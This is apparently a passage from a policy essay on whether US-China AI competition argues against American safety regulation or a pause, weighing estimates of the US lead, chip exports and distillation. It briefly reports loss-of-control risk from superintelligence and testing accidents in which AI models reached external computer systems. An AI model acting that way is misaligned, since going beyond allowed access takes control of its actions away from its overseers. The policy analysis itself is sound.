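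His second answer is that deregulation makes a country less secure whether or not it stays ahead. In the near term, he worries most about disinformation. In May 2023, a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved the stock market. The remedies he describes, which all depend on regulation, are labels showing where a picture came from, disclosure of how platforms choose what to promote, and liability for platforms that ignore foreseeable harm. For the next few years, he worries about AI that helps small groups make biological weapons, and he wants governments to check risky models and screen orders for synthetic DNA.

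These examples support the argument well because the rules protect Americans even from foreign AI. A DNA supplier that checks its orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer got help from an American model or a Chinese one. Safety tests on American models do nothing about a Chinese model that anyone can download. Abiri's argument is therefore strongest for domestic defences. It supports limits on American developers only if their own models are a large part of the danger, as the break-ins of summer 2026 suggest.

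Abiri also considers the long-term argument that democracies must build AGI first to give it good values. He replies that without strong safeguards, other countries would copy or steal it. He answers the objection that researchers need the newest models to learn how to make them safe by saying that staged releases and mandatory tests would still let them work. He cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, after which biologists resumed experiments with recombinant DNA under graded safety rules. The biologists had an easier task than AI companies would, because most of them worked in universities and had nothing to sell yet.

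Rendall and colleagues add two dangers of racing that do not involve an accident with AI: the United States might lose, and the race could start a war. Nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so a government that feared being disarmed might strike first. The third danger they describe is losing control of superintelligence. The dominance doctrine assumes that whoever builds superintelligence can control it, and if that assumption is wrong, building it first would not be a victory.

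The fourth premise therefore involves comparing two kinds of loss. Suppose a safety law would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 8 per cent, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20 to 25 per cent. The law is worth having if a Chinese lead would be less than 40 per cent as bad as the catastrophe. Someone who thinks AI will change the economy without letting any country dominate would probably support the law. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be as bad as the catastrophe should oppose it, but should then support almost any other measure that keeps China behind, even an expensive one.

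### Selling chips to the rival

The obvious way to slow Chinese AI development is to keep advanced chips out of China. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of AI and says a shortage of it is what holds Chinese laboratories back. An executive at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge".

The Trump administration has nevertheless allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a limited-performance chip, in the same summer as the Action Plan, to the dismay of national security experts in Washington. In December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. Modern Diplomacy's *The Power of the AI Chip* (2026) describes the authorisation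 as a way of signalling power.

Trump defended the sales on more commercial grounds, saying they would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, since the government would take 25 per cent. He also said the conditions would protect national security and that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were not part of the deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had defended the H20 sales on strategic grounds, arguing that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology.

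Jobs and revenue are ordinary reasons for trade, but they cannot justify strengthening a rival if staying ahead of it is all that matters. Lutnick's reason fits the stated fear better, because Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers have fewer customers and may improve more slowly if Chinese companies buy from Nvidia. Anthropic doubts this, because Beijing was spending heavily on its own chips years before the export controls began. The same Chinese executive also dismissed the idea that imports would slow China's efforts to supply its own chips. Abiri, by contrast, thinks the controls have pushed Chinese companies to become more efficient. If he is right, the sales helped China less than they seem to have.

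Other US government actions are consistent with a fear of Chinese competition in AI. Prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The White House has published a memo on distillation, and the US still tries to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines. But American export law covers the sale of chips, not their use from abroad, so Chinese companies can train models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres.

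The administration partly fails the consistency test. Its officials may sincerely fear China but disagree about chips, or they may have wanted something from Beijing in return. Members of Congress who oppose both regulation and chip sales are consistent. Still, the defence that the H200 is an older chip works only if America is far enough ahead to sell it safely, and a country that can give up some of its lead for export revenue could also give up some for safety testing.

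Anthropic passes this test more easily, since it wants both tighter export controls and federal safety rules. The controls would also weaken its competitors, so it gives up little by being consistent. But its paper reverses the usual argument. Anthropic expects a neck-and-neck race to make companies skip precautions and governments afraid to regulate, and it wants a longer US lead partly for that reason. An official who accepted everything Anthropic says about the Chinese threat could still conclude that the United States should restrict chip exports and regulate its own AI developers.

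### Which premises depend on the size of the lead

The first and third premises concern what China wants and does, so judging them does not require measuring America's lead. China plainly wants to be a leading power in AI, but the evidence that its government is racing to build superintelligence is weak. The claim that China will not regulate AI is false. It probably will not slow down alone, and no one yet knows whether it would do so under an agreement.

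Whenever a rule delays AI development, assessing the second premise requires measuring the US lead over China. The size of the lead also affects the fourth premise, because it determines how much a delay raises the chance that China overtakes the United States. Even an exact figure would not settle the fourth premise, because people would still disagree about whether a temporary Chinese lead could become permanent and how bad that would be.

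Competition with China is a weak argument against some rules, such as mandatory incident reporting, regardless of the size of America's lead. A developer can report a serious accident without pausing model training, and Chinese experts also want to require such reports.

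## Whether China would overtake if American companies slowed down

Unlike incident reporting, a six-month halt would stop American training altogether while Chinese developers kept working. Whether they would overtake depends on how far behind they are and how much of their progress comes from American models. Researchers can estimate the gap fairly well, but they know much less about how much Chinese developers rely on American models.

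### How far behind Chinese models are

The research organisation Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and measures how long ago an American model first beat that score by more than one point. Up to the end of 2025, this gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The longest gap was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

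A single estimate of the gap is much less certain than the average. Epoch AI puts the score of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model from December 2025, between 141 and 147. The best American score rose by about seven points between April and November of that year, or roughly one point a month. An error of three points in the Chinese score would therefore shift the gap by about three months.

Epoch AI's method also measures the time since American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. A government considering a pause needs to know how long China will take to match today's American models. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* defines the gap in roughly this way, as the time one country needs to develop what another already has. The two measures agree only if China now improves its models as fast as America did.

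Public release dates probably understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, adds two months to account for this, based on the writer's personal estimate, which brings the lead to nine months.

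The UK's AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in the summer of 2026. NDTV reports that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. According to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, the institute tested whether models could find security flaws, analyse encryption and carry out longer cyberattacks on their own. China may be closer in hacking than in general ability, and hacking is one of the abilities that worry governments most.

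A Stanford University report said in April 2026 that China had "nearly erased" the American lead, according to *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). In July Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model intelligence. But a small gap in scores can take a long time to close. On Epoch AI's index, American developers took seven months in 2025 to improve by about 5 per cent.

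A ranking taken just after a release also shows a follower at its best. By mid-September Kimi K3 had fallen to ninth, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October and scored 162 on Epoch AI's index. An American model had first exceeded that score on 23 April, six months earlier, as StanislavKrym points out in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the gap may grow to nine months. Most of these estimates fall between four and nine months, and the lower ones come mainly from hacking tests and from the period before September.

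### From 16 times the computing power to a lead of six months

All of these estimates describe Chinese developers who can learn from American models. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the gap that would exist if America slowed down matters more for pacing than the current gap. They separate what China can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training material and espionage.

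ChinaTalk tried to answer that question in December 2026, using a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to the study, the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage alone should put America about 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months. This leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI observes.

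According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the institute's estimate makes distillation worth as much as four times the chips. The numbers are consistent if each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months. Sixteen times the power is four doublings, or 13 months, and four times is two doublings, or 6.5 months.

The result depends heavily on the ratio of 16, and other writers give lower ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, a ratio of 5.3. At 3.25 months per doubling, and with an actual lead of 6.5 months, these ratios leave very different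 amounts for American help to explain:

| American advantage in computing power | Lead it implies | Months that American help would explain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 times (Institute for Progress) | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 9 times (Parrack) | 10.3 months | 3.8 |
| 7 times (Wang) | 9.1 months | 2.6 |
| 5.3 times (Federal Reserve) | 7.8 months | 1.3 |

The lower ratios seem to describe whole countries. The institute's comparison of the laboratories that train the models is better for this purpose. But if the institute has overestimated the ratio, it has probably overestimated China's dependence too.

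ChinaTalk's adjustments do not quite fit the institute's figures either. If the true American lead is nine months and American help is worth at least 6.5 months to China, China would be more than 15 months behind without that help, but the difference in computing power accounts for only 13 months.

### Why a follower slows when the leader does

American developers increasingly improve their models through reinforcement learning, which involves much trial and error. This training uses more than half of their computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A company that distils their models can collect the successful attempts and skip most of the failures. The article argues that Chinese developers, like a water-skier behind a boat, can keep up with American ones and at moments go faster, but will not overtake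 them.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", as when a cyclist rides behind another to save energy, because distillation is only part of what a follower gains. A follower can also wait for training data to get cheaper, read about methods that worked, or hear about them from researchers who change jobs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final training of the models it released. Much of the rest went to finding out what to train, and a competitor who learns the answer can avoid much of that cost.

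If American companies stopped producing new models, Chinese companies would have to do more of this searching themselves. They could do it, but more slowly at first. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would stop distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a Chinese news site paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass".

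### What a six-month pause would cost

The following illustration uses invented values for China's dependence. Let L be the American lead in months, d the length of an American pause, and k the share of China's progress that comes from new American models. During the pause China loses that share and moves at only 1 − k of its usual speed. It gains d(1 − k) months, so the lead that remains is

L − d(1 − k).

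With a lead of seven months and a pause of six:

| Share of progress from new American models (k) | Lead left after six months | Pause after which China draws level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 month | 7 months |
| 0.5 | 4 months | 14 months |
| 0.8 | 5.8 months | 35 months |

America stays ahead in every row, but its lead almost disappears when k = 0. A year at half speed loses six months of American progress, so it reduces the lead as much as a six-month pause.

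In his September essay, Amodei wrote that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", which is what the formula gives when k = 0. ChinaTalk's main conclusion is that k is well above zero, so America could slow down by more than many people think without losing its lead.

The institute's estimate is consistent with different values of k, because closing half the gap is different from supplying half the progress. If distillation always halves the gap there would otherwise be, a six-month pause would cut the gap without distillation from 13 months to seven, and the actual gap from 6.5 months to 3.5. China would gain three months in six, so k would be 0.5. If distillation instead always puts China 6.5 months ahead of where it would otherwise be, the same pause would cut the actual gap from 6.5 months to half a month, and k would be 0. The second assumption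 cannot hold for long, since a company learns little from a model no better than its own, but it might hold for part of a pause.

### Stopping training or delaying release

ChinaTalk considers two kinds of slowdown. In one, the government restricts what developers use, such as computing power or AI systems that automate research. In the other, developers keep training but hold finished models back longer for testing.

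A limit on computing power would shorten the American lead by less than it might seem, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the computing power. If American companies gave up half of theirs, their advantage would fall from 16 times to eight, and the implied lead would fall from 13 months to 9.75. If distillation still closed half the gap, the actual lead would be about 4.9 months instead of 6.5. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that such restrictions would remove a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. The effect of a ban on automating AI research is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much faster the research would have gone.

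Delaying release could even lengthen the lead. In the illustration with k = 0.5, suppose Chinese companies learn only from models on sale. If American companies release nothing new for six months but keep improving their models internally, they advance six months and China advances three, so the true lead grows from seven months to ten. But customers would compare the newest Chinese model with an ageing American one, and that gap would shrink to four months. The American companies would lose some sales, though ChinaTalk argues that the money would not necessarily go to their Chinese competitors.

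The argument that longer testing before release would let China overtake is therefore weak, unless the concern is sales. But delaying release also does less for safety than pausing development, because it does not slow work on more dangerous models and would not prevent accidents during testing, such as those in which Anthropic's models reached external computer systems.

### Where the formula fails

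During a pause, Chinese companies could keep learning from the American models already on sale and from outputs they had saved. The formula omits this, because it ends China's benefit from American models on the first day. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times. If such a stockpile kept China at full speed for the first three months, a six-month pause with k = 0.5 would leave an American lead of 2.5 months instead of four.

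Theft of a model's weights could end the lead overnight, whatever the value of k, and during a pause the American company would not be building a better model. A pause is therefore much riskier if developers ignore security than if they protect their weights, as Anthropic says it is doing until January.

The most serious difficulty is AI that speeds up its own development. Suppose Chinese models became good enough during the pause to double the speed of China's own research. With k = 0.5, China would gain six months instead of three and be only a month behind. It would not need new American models for this, because its models would keep what they had already learned. But Parrack argues that as AI improves, more computing power means more AI researchers and more experiments at once, which favours America once it resumes. The worst pause would be one that stopped American companies just before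 AI could speed up its own development and let a Chinese company reach that point first.

The formula depends on conditions that a very long pause would change. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that America will win a race decided by about 2028, but acknowledges that China would be in a strong position if the decisive acceleration came only in the 2030s. By then China might make enough of its own advanced chips, and its larger electricity supply would matter more.

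The value of k also varies between Chinese companies. Interconnected argues that independent laboratories distil because they are short of good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. If Moonshot were seven months behind with k = 0.8, and ByteDance ten months behind with k = 0, a six-month American pause would leave Moonshot 5.8 months behind and ByteDance four. An estimate based on today's best Chinese model would therefore leave out the company that gained most.

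### How good the evidence on distillation is

Most of what outsiders know about Chinese distillation of American models comes from the American companies that want to stop it. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all published reports of distillation campaigns. In the most detailed report, Anthropic accused three Chinese firms of using more than 24,000 accounts to distill its models. Anthropic has since asked Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, and China denies extracting capabilities from American models. Anthropic can count messages on its own service, so its totals may well be right, but they do not measure how much the messages improved any model.

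Experiments give some idea of how much a model gains from training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. But a small model copying a much stronger one in mathematics has more to learn than a model already close to the frontier. ChinaTalk calls this kind of evidence useful but scarce.

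People who work on language models disagree about how much distilling American models helps Chinese companies. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by someone at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils, argues that distilled data mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big gains come afterwards. Chinese companies could pay experts at home for similar data, and distil mainly because it is cheaper and easier. On this view, losing access to American models would raise their costs more than it slowed them down. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that the campaigns Anthropic reported probably had very mixed effects, and notes that nobody knows how much use went undetected.

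Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, which agrees with the Institute for Progress. But his estimate may not be an independent check, because he has also written for the institute, including *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* with Fist and colleagues.

The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues instead that Chinese models have trailed by a steady few months because each one follows a round of distillation. A steady disadvantage in computing power would also produce a steady lag, so the pattern is weak evidence for either explanation.

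### Barriers to distillation and Chinese efficiency

American companies have made distillation harder since the summer by hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated filters to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, and it may give up 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue as a result. Giving up that much revenue counts in Anthropic's favour on the consistency test, although blocking competitors also helps it commercially.

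The barriers may not last. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways round them, and ChinaTalk describes a grey market where resellers provide access to Claude through foreign proxies. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, where in ChinaTalk's view China has learned most from American models, the code and many of the steps a model takes remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

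If the barriers do work, they will slow Chinese companies as much as a pause would have. A later pause would then not slow them further, but America would begin it with a longer lead. With k = 0.5, six months of complete barriers would lengthen the lead from seven months to ten, and a six-month pause after that would bring it back to seven. This assumes that Chinese companies do not adapt. If they had found other data and regained their full speed by the time the pause began, the pause would reduce the lead to four months.

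Tom's Hardware reports early signs that Chinese developers are struggling. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed releases because of a chip shortage, and DeepSeek is said to be having trouble with the new barriers. Washington tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it is too early to say how much of any slowdown comes from the barriers.

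Chinese companies might also make up for a lack of chips by using the ones they have more efficiently. DeepSeek has invented ways to do this, including a method that reduces the memory a model needs. ChinaTalk is not convinced that such methods would let China overtake, and cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect laboratories with less computing power to find better software faster. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, and they can also adopt Chinese inventions. But knowledge spreads in both directions. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

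Parrack also says China might pool its computing power in a single project while American companies remain divided. That would help China, but Hindustan Times reports that each of America's technology giants has more computing power than all their Chinese competitors combined. America's advantage depends partly on its own policy, because about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips by the end of 2027, according to 80,000 Hours.

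### A lead that is never large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, doubts that better estimates would settle the argument. People in Washington told her that America needed stricter export controls and a longer lead before it could be comfortable with pacing. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify a size either.

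Qian thinks people keep arguing that China would overtake because they fear losing the race, even when the measurements do not support the claim. If someone shows that Chinese models are months behind, they reply that China has some other advantage that will soon make a difference. She examines several of these advantages and concludes that they matter little over the length of a pause.

Talent is one factor in whether China would overtake. Chinese laboratories are smaller than American ones, offer less computing power for experiments, and pay roughly an eighth as much. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese researchers are leaving America in large numbers. It does not cover people who never left China, and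 80,000 Hours reports that a growing number of China's best graduates stay there to work.

Another possible advantage for China is electricity. It generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity is of little use for AI without advanced chips. Qian also says that China has less electricity per person, but this is a weaker point because a data centre needs a large supply in one place, not a high national average.

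China's advantage in data is also smaller than it looks. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of the text on the web, and platforms such as WeChat keep their users' posts from outsiders. Developers also rely less on raw text than they used to. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that the first stage of training took 67 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 7 per cent by late 2026. The later stages need specialised data, and Qian says China's industry for producing it is far behind America's, but the writer from Zyphra thinks the industry could grow quickly if Chinese companies needed it.

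Qian's answers are strongest for a pause of a few months, which is too short for new power stations or graduates to change the result. They would not reassure someone considering a five-year pause.

It is also reasonable to want some margin. When estimates run from four to nine months, a careful official will plan for fewer than nine. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead to allow more time to manage the risks of AI, although they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh the drawbacks. Their aim is sensible, but extra time helps only if the government is prepared to use it at some point.

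### A number that could prove the claim wrong

An official can make the claim testable by stating the lead that would be enough. The formula gives a way to choose one. Suppose the official wants America to be at least three months ahead when the delay ends. The lead has to cover those three months and whatever China gains in the meantime:

| Delay in training | Lead needed if k = 0 | Lead needed if k = 0.5 |
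|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 4.4 months | 3.7 months |
| Six months | 9 months | 6 months |
| One year | 15 months | 9 months |

Competition with China is a poor reason to refuse a six-week delay, since nearly all estimates of the American lead are above 4.4 months. It is a good reason not to stop alone for a year, unless China depends on American models for at least half its progress and the highest estimates of the lead are right. Whether it is a good reason to refuse a six-month pause depends on who is right about distillation. Even AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) says that Washington needs to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return.

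The official should also say how to measure the lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities America needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Someone worried about cyberattacks might choose the AI Security Institute's tests, and someone worried about the economy might choose a general index. People who want a pause should meet the same standard and say how small the lead would have to become before they ended the pause.

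David Sacks is one of the few officials to have put a number on America's lead over China in AI. In 2025 he said that America was "only maybe three to six months ahead", according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that it was "only six to nine months ahead" and that every month therefore counted. He used the word "only" both times but did not say in either statement what lead would be enough. An official who had said in advance that nine months was enough might still have a good reason to ask for more, for instance if a Chinese company stole a model's weights. But if he asked for more just because America had reached nine months, competition with China would no longer explain his refusal to slow down.
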